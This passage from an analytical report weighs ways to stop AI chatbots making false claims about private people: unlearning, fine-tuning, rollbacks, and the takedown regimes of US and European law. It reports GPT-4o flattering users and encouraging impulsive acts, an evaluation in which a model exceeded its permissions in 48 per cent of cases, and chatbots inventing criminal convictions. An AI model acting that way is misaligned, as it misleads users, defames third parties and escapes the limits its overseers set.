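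*ShadowBench* (2026) tested all three on two models of about eight billion parameters, small by current standards. It used direct questions that named the person or thing the models were meant to forget, indirect questions that relied on associations with it, and control questions that the models should still have been able to answer.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
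|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions: word overlap with the expected answer | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Indirect questions: accuracy | 100% | 58 to 69% | 100% | 35 to 40% |
| Control questions: accuracy | 100% | 74 to 77% | 100% | 37 to 52% |

On Qwen, the method that did best on direct questions cut the overlap by almost two-thirds, but the model still answered 65 per cent of the indirect questions correctly. Part of the drop on indirect questions was probably due to general damage, because the model also failed about a quarter of the control questions. On Llama, the methods removed more but ruined the model. A provider that tested only the complainant's name would have counted several of these runs as successes.

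The same problem appears in models that handle images. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that many tests cannot show whether a model has forgotten a concept or only the particular examples used to remove it. When they retested leading methods on knowledge from models' original training, they found substantial gaps in generalisation. An earlier benchmark, TOFU (2024), used 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. According to *FAME* (2025), no method deleted this material completely without making the model worse.

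Later benchmarks are more demanding. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes one with 700 facts about 100 fictitious people and 48 logical rules, included because a model may be able to work out a deleted fact from those that remain. For example, if a man's father's name is deleted from his own record, the model may still be able to infer it from knowing who his siblings are and who their father is.

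Unlearning makes most sense for something the model learned, such as a home address or a defamatory article. If the model invented a conviction, there may be nothing to remove, and removing true information about the teacher could lead the model to fill the gap with new falsehoods. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a benchmark, built from Wikipedia biographies, that tests for such fabrication. Until unlearning methods improve, a provider that must keep a home address out of its answers may do better to filter it now and delete it from the next model's training data.

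### Fine-tuning against a whole type of failure

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, works better when the target is a general habit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents had to reduce ten kinds of failure in open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Two of these bear directly on false statements about people: making claims that a supplied source does not support, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. The agents proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluation rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

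For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had tried to address. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after a first trial, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts.

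When the agents tried to improve the score on a single test, the result did not generalise, but it did when they used three to five different tests of the same failure. By analogy, a provider that fine-tunes its model until it no longer gives a harmful answer to the complainant's own question may have fixed little else. To fix the whole type of failure, the provider needs a varied set of tests, which a single complaint does not supply.

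The computing was cheap, at about $4 an hour for each agent. Five agents running for the maximum of 48 hours would cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs would add 75 hours of processor time. In the previous section's example, the original notice rule made a systemic fix worthwhile if it cost less than $96,000. But these computing costs don't include building the tests or checking a commercial product for side effects. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive later training, and they warn that the methods may harm unmeasured abilities.

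They also tried a model closer to a commercial one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 per cent on a combined safety measure, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This makes it less plausible that a large provider could not afford such repairs, at least for failures that someone already knows how to measure. Those could include a tendency to invent convictions, but not a rare falsehood about one private person.

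### New models and how often they guess

Retraining a leading model costs far more than any individual complaint, but providers regularly train new models to compete. A repair that can wait for the next model may therefore add little cost. But waiting leaves people exposed to the harm in the meantime, and the fault may recur in the new model.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has found that models differ widely in their "hallucination rate". Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly, which also include those it answers partially or not at all. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*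 (2026) reports a November rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model with a low rate can also give fewer correct answers. Argon answered 48 per cent of all questions correctly, so its 4 per cent rate means that it got about 2 per cent wrong and gave no full answer to the other half. The published scores for Opus 5.5 imply that it got about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. Users who want as many correct answers as possible might prefer Opus, but the teacher would be safer with Argon.

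The trade-off can change, however. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The improvement then partly reversed. On a revised set of questions, the rate was 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 59 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rates also depend on the questions. Argon scored 15 per cent on the earlier set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and, later the same day, 2 per cent. A regulator using such a figure would have to specify the test in advance. The Artificial Analysis questions cover fields such as law, health and software, so the results do not measure how often a model defames private people. They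 show that developers can build leading models that guess much less often, but not what the change cost or whether any complaint prompted it.

OpenAI linked an incident more clearly to a broader test. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it built an evaluation of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the repair.

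### Withdrawing a model: the GPT-4o rollback

A provider can also limit who gets a model. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google at first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders and promised a broad release after it had gathered feedback and revised the safeguards. Once a model is in use, withdrawing it is the broadest change available, and it can be quick.

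On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints from users, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users (quoted in Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*).

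OpenAI could move this fast because an earlier version of GPT-4o was ready to use, so it did not have to repair the new one first. Willison (2025) notes that the model had received five major updates since its launch. OpenAI worked on the cause afterwards. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change its training techniques, the standing instructions it gives the model and its safeguards.

The reports that led to the rollback were public complaints from many customers about a fault they could see for themselves. A private letter from one defamed teacher would put far less commercial pressure on the company. A rollback would also help her only if an earlier version of the chatbot did not have the fault. If every version has made up criminal convictions, the provider can only stop the chatbot from answering such questions or take it offline until a repair is ready.

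## Takedown of hosted copies: what copyright notices and European hosting law produced

Copyright owners in the United States have sent takedown notices under the same statute since 1998, so there is a long record of how companies respond to notice. Many hosts have only removed the reported file. YouTube also built a system that checks uploads against a library of protected works, although the statute did not require one. European law began with a similar notice rule and has since added duties that extend beyond the reported item.

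### Section 512(c), step by step

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added section 512 to the Copyright Act, which contains four safe harbours. The one in section 512(c) covers services that host users' uploads. The process usually starts with a notice. Goodyear explains that the notice must substantially include six things: a signature, the work infringed, the infringing material and where to find it, the sender's contact details, a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and a statement under penalty of perjury that the sender is authorised to act for the owner. If a notice identifies the work, the material and the sender but lacks the rest, the host must contact the sender and try to complete it.

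The host must then remove the material "expeditiously", without having to decide who is right. The uploader can send a counter-notice, which the host passes on to the complainant. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant has gone to court. A host that follows these steps is protected whether it removes the material or puts it back.

The safe harbour has other conditions. The host must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. But it does not have to monitor its service or look for infringement. If a different user uploads the same film the next day, the host generally has no obligation to the owner until a new notice arrives. In the cost model, q is close to 1 however often the film returns, because under the statute,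 repeat infringement counts against the user, not the host.

### Why general knowledge is not enough

In February 2007 the media company Viacom sent YouTube one notice covering some 100,000 clips, and YouTube removed almost all of them by the next business day. Viacom still sued a month later, seeking $1 billion. It argued that YouTube knew the site was full of unlicensed television and had waited for owners to point out each clip.

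A host loses the protection of Section 512(c) if it fails to act on actual knowledge of infringement, or on facts that make infringement "apparent" (red-flag knowledge). In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York held in *Viacom v. YouTube* that both kinds of knowledge must concern specific items. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that if general awareness were enough, a host would have to search for the infringing files, which the statute exempts it from doing. The two kinds still differ, because actual knowledge depends on what the host believed about a clip, while red-flag knowledge depends on whether the facts it knew would have made that clip's infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

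YouTube's staff had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that these estimates could not, by themselves, show knowledge of particular infringements. It sent the case back because some internal emails referred to particular clips, and because wilful blindness to specific infringements could also count as knowledge. YouTube won again in 2013, and the companies settled the following year.

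### Cox and the repeat infringer

An internet access provider stores no files to take down. Ochoa notes that the notice-and-takedown provisions do not apply to it, but it still needs a policy on repeat infringers to qualify for a safe harbour. Two lawsuits against Cox Communications, an access provider with about six million subscribers, therefore tested this policy requirement, the only part of section 512 that deals with recurring infringement.

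The music company BMG brought the first suit. The appeals court's 2018 opinion in *BMG v. Cox* describes a thirteen-step policy under which Cox counted no more than one notice per subscriber per day, reset the count every six months and limited how many notices it would accept from each sender. Cox also objected to the settlement offers in notices from BMG's agent, Rightscorp, and deleted all of those notices unread. A jury awarded BMG $25 million. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had let the jury find Cox liable on the basis that it should have known of the infringement, but the court agreed that Cox had lost its safe harbour by failing to carry out its own policy.

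Sony and other record companies brought the second case. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), their agent sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. The record companies pointed out that Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified to it. Even if that figure is right, it excludes infringement that the record companies' software failed to detect. The jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works.

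In March 2026 all nine justices sided with Cox. Seven held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement. A claimant can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. The record companies argued that this would make the DMCA's safe harbour pointless for access providers. The majority answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses" and does not impose liability.

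Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had consigned the safe harbour to "obsolescence". In her example, an access provider can, without risk, sell a connection to a customer who says a more scrupulous competitor cut him off after years of piracy. For access providers, the ruling reduces the cost of a recurrence (D in the model) almost to nothing.

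### What remains of liability for ignoring notices

Hosts' position is less certain because they can delete the infringing copy. Six days after the *Cox* ruling, a federal judge in California let a photographer's company, Michael Grecco Productions, proceed against Twitter. The company says it sent notices about 111 works and that Twitter did nothing. The judge accepted that leaving an image up after notice could be direct infringement, because Twitter, not its users, had made that choice. She also allowed the contributory infringement claim, distinguishing *Cox* in a footnote.

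Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony*, doubts that the Twitter ruling would survive an appeal and notes that another Californian court rejected a similar theory of direct infringement against YouTube in June. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) finds a workable distinction in the Twitter ruling between Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement, and Twitter, which allegedly ignored specific notices altogether. Even on that reading, a modest compliance programme might be enough to avoid liability. In *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, Goldman describes another case, in which the claimant relied on eBay's knowledge of the alleged infringement and lost.

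The details of the notice matter too. Grecco's company had earlier sued TikTok over 22 photographs, and a judge rejected that complaint because it did not say when the company had sent its notices or how they identified the images. *Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits from infringement it has the right and ability to control. A host that ignores a detailed notice therefore still takes a real risk, and removing the file remains an easy way to avoid it.

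The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, told Congress that the ruling in *Cox v. Sony* had changed access providers' incentives to curb infringement, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*. She has raised the possibility of writing contributory infringement into the statute, though the White House is unlikely to support this, according to Complete Music Update (2026). IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) argues that the ruling left the cooperative system for dealing with infringement in place. Data on how many warnings and suspensions access providers have issued since March 2026 would help settle the disagreement.

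### Takedown without a statute

In trademark law, courts created the notice rule themselves. The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeit rings, and in 2010 the appeals court that later decided *Viacom* ruled that eBay was liable only for listings it specifically knew were counterfeit and failed to remove. Knowing that counterfeits were common on the site was not enough. Goodyear describes this as a common-law version of notice-and-takedown, with almost none of the DMCA's detail. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* notes that after *Cox* the trademark rule may reach further than the copyright rule. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to narrow the trademark rule.

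Goodyear examined the published trademark policies of the forty-five platforms in his sample. Thirty-eight stated what a notice must contain, and together they asked for thirty-nine different pieces of information. Most borrowed the DMCA's six requirements. Fewer than half had a public policy on repeat infringers, and fewer than half had a public counter-notice procedure. This suggests that platforms readily copy the takedown procedure but often omit the parts that deal with repeat infringement and mistaken takedowns. However, published policies are an imperfect guide to practice, and some platforms may ban repeat infringers without announcing it.

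eBay itself did far more than the court required. It spent up to $20 million a year on trust and safety, had more than 200 employees working only on infringement, and ran a "fraud engine" that searched for suspicious listings before anyone complained. This is a striking change from its reported refusal to screen auctions in 1999. The notice rule cannot explain the change, because it asked for none of this. A more likely explanation is that counterfeits cheat eBay's own buyers, who may stop using the site.

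### The European rule and the duties added to it

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which replaced similar provisions from 2000, also protects hosts from liability for illegal content that users store with them. Under Article 6, a host loses this protection if it has actual knowledge of illegal content and does not act expeditiously. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent can take the place of actual knowledge. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor.

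Article 16 requires every host to provide an electronic reporting system that is easy to find and use. The system must make it easy for the sender to explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, provide a name and email address (except in reports of child sexual abuse) and confirm a good-faith belief that the report is accurate. A notice creates actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must tell the sender what it decided. Article 16 goes further than the American trademark standard in *Tiffany*, which leaves platforms free to make reporting difficult, although Goodyear considers that European law adds nothing to that standard.

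European courts can also order a host to keep material down. In 2016 a Facebook user called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "lousy traitor", a "corrupt oaf" and a member of a "fascist party". In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical posts by anyone, as well as equivalent ones. Equivalent posts carry essentially the same message and contain the elements specified in the order, such as the person's name. The host must be able to find them with automated tools, without assessing for itself whether they are unlawful.

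That last condition protects hosts from having to act as judges, but it also limits the duty. The same order about the schoolteacher would cover rewordings of the claim that she pleaded guilty to embezzlement, but probably not an accusation of fraud at a different school.

Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive goes further for large services that organise and promote users' uploads. It treats the service as making the works available, so the service is liable for unlicensed uploads unless it has made its best efforts to obtain a licence, made its best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified to it, and promptly removed reported copies and tried to prevent their return. Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties. Poland challenged the article, and in 2022 the Court of Justice upheld it on the understanding that services may not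 use filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

In December 2025 the same court removed the need for notice in some cases. An advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia deleted it less than an hour after she complained, which was an almost perfect response under a notice rule. The deletion did not protect her, because other websites had already copied the advertisement.

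The court held under data protection law that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the hosting safe harbour to avoid it. Before publication, a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, check whether the advertiser is the person shown, and refuse the advertisement if not, unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. Russmedia ran a marketplace and had reserved broad rights to use its customers' advertisements, so it is unclear how far the ruling extends to social networks.

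| Rule | What the host must stop | Consequence if the material returns |
|---|---|---|
| Section 512(c) | The reported item | Usually none until a new notice |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 6 and 16 | The reported item | Usually none until a new notice |
| Order of the kind in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | Identical and equivalent posts | Breach of a court order |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17 | Works that owners have identified | Liability, unless the service made its best efforts |
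| *Russmedia* | Advertisements with sensitive data and no legal basis | Possible liability without any notice |

The last three rules require a host to look for unreported material, at least within a defined class, which pushes the host towards filtering for that class. None of them addresses why users post such material, which a host may have little power to change.

### What hosts did with the notices

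The most detailed study of American practice is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen service providers and copyright owners, and found three types of host. "DMCA Classic" hosts receive few notices and check them by hand. "DMCA Auto" hosts receive so many, mostly from automated senders, that they also process them automatically. "DMCA Plus" hosts do more than the statute requires, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly.

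Many of the hosts belonged to the Classic group. Some smaller hosts feared that courts or competitors would come to expect filters they could not afford. The interviews were confidential, which probably made the answers franker but prevents anyone from checking them. The participants were also not a random sample. Still, the interviews give little support to the idea that takedown notices gradually lead every host to adopt deeper measures.

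The three researchers also drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million submitted over six months in 2013. In 4.2 per cent of the sample, the material complained about plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own, which implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. The researchers found 28.4 per cent questionable for reasons such as a possible fair-use defence or an unclear description. Almost all the requests concerned links in Google's search results, so these rates may not apply to hosted files. Most of the requests also came from professional senders. In a smaller set of requests about Google's image search, where individuals sent more of the notices, about 70 per cent looked questionable, although one prolific sender accounted for much of that.

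Some senders abuse the system deliberately. An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter (2006) found that businesses targeting apparent competitors had sent 57 per cent of the notices about links in Google's index. In 2022 Shreya Tewari of Lumen, an archive of takedown notices at Harvard, identified almost 34,000 notices that appeared to rely on backdated copies. The sender copies an unwelcome news article onto another website, gives the copy an earlier date and reports the original as infringing.

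The DMCA allows victims to sue over knowing misrepresentations, but such cases are rare, and the perjury statement in a notice covers only the sender's authority to act. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield also found that uploaders seldom use counter-notices. Hosts have little reason to challenge a doubtful notice, because a host that leaves an infringing file up can owe up to $150,000 in damages per work if the infringement is wilful.

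### Why YouTube built Content ID

YouTube's Content ID is the clearest exception to the pattern of narrow fixes. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy, and the system compares users' uploads with it. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take the advertising revenue. The system handled 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021). Van der Sar's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (2026) reports 2.5 billion claims for all of 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024.

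The volume of notices gave YouTube one reason to automate. If owners had sent even a tenth of the 2025 claims as notices, and each had cost a dollar to process, YouTube would have spent $250 million. YouTube says it has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in copyright tools over the years. But volume alone did not force Cox to do much, and section 512 allowed YouTube to keep deleting clips one by one.

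The order of events suggests that licensing led YouTube to develop content matching. In September 2006, six months before Viacom sued, YouTube announced a deal with Warner Music that relied on a planned system for identifying music and reporting royalties. YouTube launched its own video-matching tool in October 2007, seven months after the lawsuit began. The threat of litigation may well have sped up the work, and the record companies could have sued in 2006 if talks had failed. But litigation alone does not easily explain why YouTube kept expanding the system after it had won in court.

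Revenue is a better explanation. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that owners chose to earn money from matched videos in the vast majority of cases, and that total payments had passed $12 billion. The owner is paid, the uploader's video stays up and YouTube keeps an audience. In effect, Content ID turns much of the infringement into licensed use, which comes closer to removing the cause of the complaint than any filter could.

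Such a bargain would not help a victim of a false accusation. The schoolteacher wants the chatbot to stop calling her an embezzler, and a share of the advertising revenue would not repair her reputation. Content ID also needs a reference copy to match, and she cannot supply one for accusations the model has not yet generated.

The system also does not serve all copyright owners equally. In the second half of 2022, about 9,000 partners had access to Content ID, mostly large companies whose works users often repost. More than 2.5 million channels could use a simpler matching tool, and everyone else had only a web form. YouTube therefore gave its most thorough tool to the owners who would otherwise have sent the most notices and who had the most to offer in a licensing deal.

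Content ID also makes mistakes. *YouTube reveals millions of incorrect copyright claims in six months* (Sato, 2021) reports that more than 2.2 million claims were overturned in the first half of 2021. That is about 0.3 per cent of the Content ID total, but it counts only claims that somebody challenged. Van der Sar notes that challenges remain rare and uploaders win more often than not, so the true error rate could be considerably higher.

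Other companies only partly followed YouTube. Goodyear found that several platforms, especially online shops, offer some trademark owners better tools than the standard form, and smaller hosts can buy matching software from specialist firms. The hosts that Urban, Karaganis and Schofield placed in the Classic group received too few notices to justify the expense. Notice rules do not prevent companies from taking deeper measures, but the companies that took them had commercial reasons that did not come from the rules.

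### Meta and the number of reports

Under the cost model, a provider could save money by making complaints harder to send. Cox's daily limits and its deletion of Rightscorp's notices were crude examples. The European Commission alleged a subtler one in preliminary findings in October 2025. It wrote that Meta's Facebook and Instagram appeared to make people take unnecessary steps to report illegal content, and to use "dark patterns", interface designs that confuse or discourage users. Meta denied breaking the law.

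Meta later offered to simplify its reporting and complaints systems. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made the offer legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry it out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). By accepting the offer, the Commission avoided having to decide whether Meta had broken the law. The case does not prove that Meta designed the old system to suppress reports, since a cumbersome form can also result from neglect or an attempt to deter false complaints.

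Article 16 regulates the reporting form itself, so it addresses cumbersome forms whatever the motive behind them. Neither section 512 nor the *Tiffany* rule regulates the form to the same extent. Comparing the number of valid reports before and after Meta's changes would roughly show how many the old design had prevented.

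## Immunity in the United States and the turn to design-defect suits

Under section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website that hosts a user's libel, threat or fraudulent advertisement usually owes the victim nothing, even after many complaints. This immunity does not cover copyright claims. Because it blocks most suits over individual posts, victims have turned to suing over the design of whole products, and chatbot makers now face dozens of such suits.

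### The problem that section 230 answered

In the early 1990s, American courts applied the law of newspapers and bookshops to online services. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, while a bookshop is liable only if it knows or has reason to know of the libel. In 1991 a federal court compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop, because CompuServe had no chance to review the disputed material before it appeared.

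Its more careful competitor, Prodigy, published rules for its message boards, used software to catch offensive words and appointed board leaders to enforce the rules. In 1994 an anonymous user of one board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. A New York court ruled the next year that Prodigy's control over its boards made it a publisher, as responsible for the accusation as a newspaper would be.

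Prodigy would have been safer if it had never screened anything. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote section 230 to remove that penalty for screening. Its main provision bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". The section also protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. It does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, so copyright owners can still rely on notice.

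### Why *Zeran* rejected liability after notice

Section 230 does not mention bookshops or other distributors, which left room to argue that a service became liable once it knew about a post. Kenneth Zeran tried this argument against America Online (AOL). In April 1995, days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted ads on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The ads gave Zeran's telephone number, and he received death threats. According to the Digital Media Law Project, AOL removed the posts when he complained, but similar ones kept appearing for several weeks despite his request to block them.

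Zeran sued over the delay, the lack of a retraction and the failure to screen for similar posts, so he wanted a duty to keep similar posts off the service (stay-down) as well as a duty to remove reported ones (takedown). In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled against him. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so section 230 protects it too. He also gave two practical reasons for rejecting liability after notice.

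One concern about notice-based liability was the heckler's veto. A service could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so it would remove whatever anyone complained about, true or false, instead of investigating each complaint.

His other reason was that notice-based liability would discourage services from screening for unlawful posts, since anything they found would count as notice. Congress had tried to prevent that outcome.

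Experience has supported the first argument. Hosts seldom challenge doubtful copyright notices, and some businesses have used such notices against competitors and unwelcome news stories. Stratton Oakmont's founder and its president both pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999, so a notice rule could have helped a fraudulent firm suppress a warning to investors.

The evidence for the second argument is mixed. In *Bouck*, the 2026 case about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the judge agreed that general knowledge of fraud is not actual knowledge of a particular fraud. But *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) reports that he accepted, at that early stage, the allegation that Meta learned the advertisements were fraudulent when it reviewed them. He added that in many cases a routine review would not create that knowledge. A cautious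 company might still conclude that reviewing fewer advertisements is safer.

However, YouTube built Content ID and eBay built its fraud engine under notice rules, because both had commercial reasons to look for unlawful material. A legislature can also protect screening without granting full immunity. Under Article 7 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith, though it must still act on what it finds.

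Immunity removes the penalty for screening but gives a service no reason to screen. In the cost model, a recurrence costs the provider nothing (D = 0), so even a $100 narrow fix isn't worth paying for unless users or advertisers care. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that Wilkinson read a broad free-speech purpose into a law that Congress had written to encourage screening and blocking. AOL won even though it had ignored a request to screen and block.

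### Immunity after dozens of complaints

In 2016, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began posting fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr. By Herrick's count, about 1,100 men came to his home and workplace because of the profiles. He said he contacted Grindr dozens of times without success, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit* (2019). He also said Scruff, a rival app with the same immunity, had removed fake profiles of him within a day.

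Herrick's lawyer, Goldberg (2019), argued that Grindr was a defective product because it lacked adequate safeguards against this kind of abuse. In a summary order, the Second Circuit dismissed the case (*Herrick v. Grindr LLC*, 2019) because the missing safeguards would have worked by finding and removing profiles, which the court regarded as a publisher's task. The order does not bind later courts, but the Supreme Court declined to review it.

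A notice rule would have required Grindr to delete each fake profile, but Herrick's former boyfriend could then have posted another. A system that recognised his device or Herrick's photographs would have been a more lasting repair. Under Section 230, Grindr did not have to delete the profiles or build such a system.

*The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), by the law professor Danielle Citron and the legal journalist Benjamin Wittes, proposed limiting the immunity to services that take "reasonable steps" to prevent or address unlawful uses. A court would judge the service's overall practices, so one missed post would not end its protection. This condition might have changed the result of the *Herrick* appeal two years later, because Grindr would have had to defend its lack of tools against a known impersonator. Deleting items one at a time would not satisfy the condition if better precautions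 were reasonable.

The main objection to Citron and Wittes's condition is that a small website might have to pay for months of litigation before learning that it was immune, because nobody can tell from a complaint alone whether a service's practices were reasonable. The condition would also not affect AI providers if section 230 does not protect their models' output, since they would have no immunity to lose.

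### How a design claim avoids the immunity

*Lemmon v. Snap* succeeded where Herrick had failed. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car, which had reached 123 miles per hour, left the road and hit a tree. Shortly before, one of them had opened a filter in Snap's app, Snapchat, that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Their parents said many users believed Snapchat would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. They alleged that Snap knew of this belief and of earlier crashes, and had responded only with warnings.

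In May 2021 a federal appeals court in California let the parents sue. It reasoned that Snap could have met the duty they claimed without monitoring or changing users' messages, by removing the speed filter or the reward. The claim therefore treated Snap as a manufacturer rather than a publisher. Snap removed the filter about six weeks later, after years of public criticism. The timing suggests that the ruling mattered, though Snap said few people used the filter.

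Section 230 therefore encourages plaintiffs to base their claims on something separate from any particular post. Suppose the accusation against the schoolteacher appeared in a user's post on a social network. She could not sue the network for leaving the post up after ten complaints, and a claim that it should have built better removal tools would probably fail, as Herrick's did. A teenager who said that autoplay and constant notifications had made him ill would have a better chance, because the network could change those features without removing anyone's words. Design-defect suits put the most pressure on a product's design, but they are of little use to someone whose whole injury comes from what another user wrote.

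Courts sometimes treat such a claim as negligence rather than product liability. In the California litigation over addictive social media, the judge dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but let a negligence claim proceed, as *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts. In March 2026 a jury in that litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Meta replied that other people's content, not the platforms themselves, had addicted the plaintiff, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports, but the judge was not persuaded.

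Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes law professor Eric Goldman's prediction that social media companies will have to "reconfigure their core offerings" unless they win on appeal. Goldman fears this will damage online speech, but he and the plaintiffs agree that design liability affects more of a product than takedown does.

In August 2026 the appeals court that decided *Lemmon* held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it immunity under section 230, which makes these suits harder to end early. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services large and small will have to pay for long lawsuits before they can win. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The ruling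 increases the pressure to settle, even when the design was not at fault.

### Whether section 230 covers generative AI

Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. When a chatbot writes a false accusation, the dispute is over whether the company behind it meets that definition.

The legal writers Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak argue that section 230 should cover generative AI. Supporters of this view mainly argue that a chatbot writes nothing until a user asks and draws on text other people wrote, so it resembles a search engine, whose automated excerpts and suggestions courts have protected. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* cites one supporter who would hold users responsible because the output depends "entirely" on their instructions, though she concedes that this would be difficult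 to prove in court.

The comparison works better when the user supplies the accusation, as in a request for a fake news story about the teacher's arrest, than when a parent asks only "Who teaches my daughter's class?" Chatbots also differ from search engines because they can produce an accusation that no page contains, while a search excerpt repeats words from a page.

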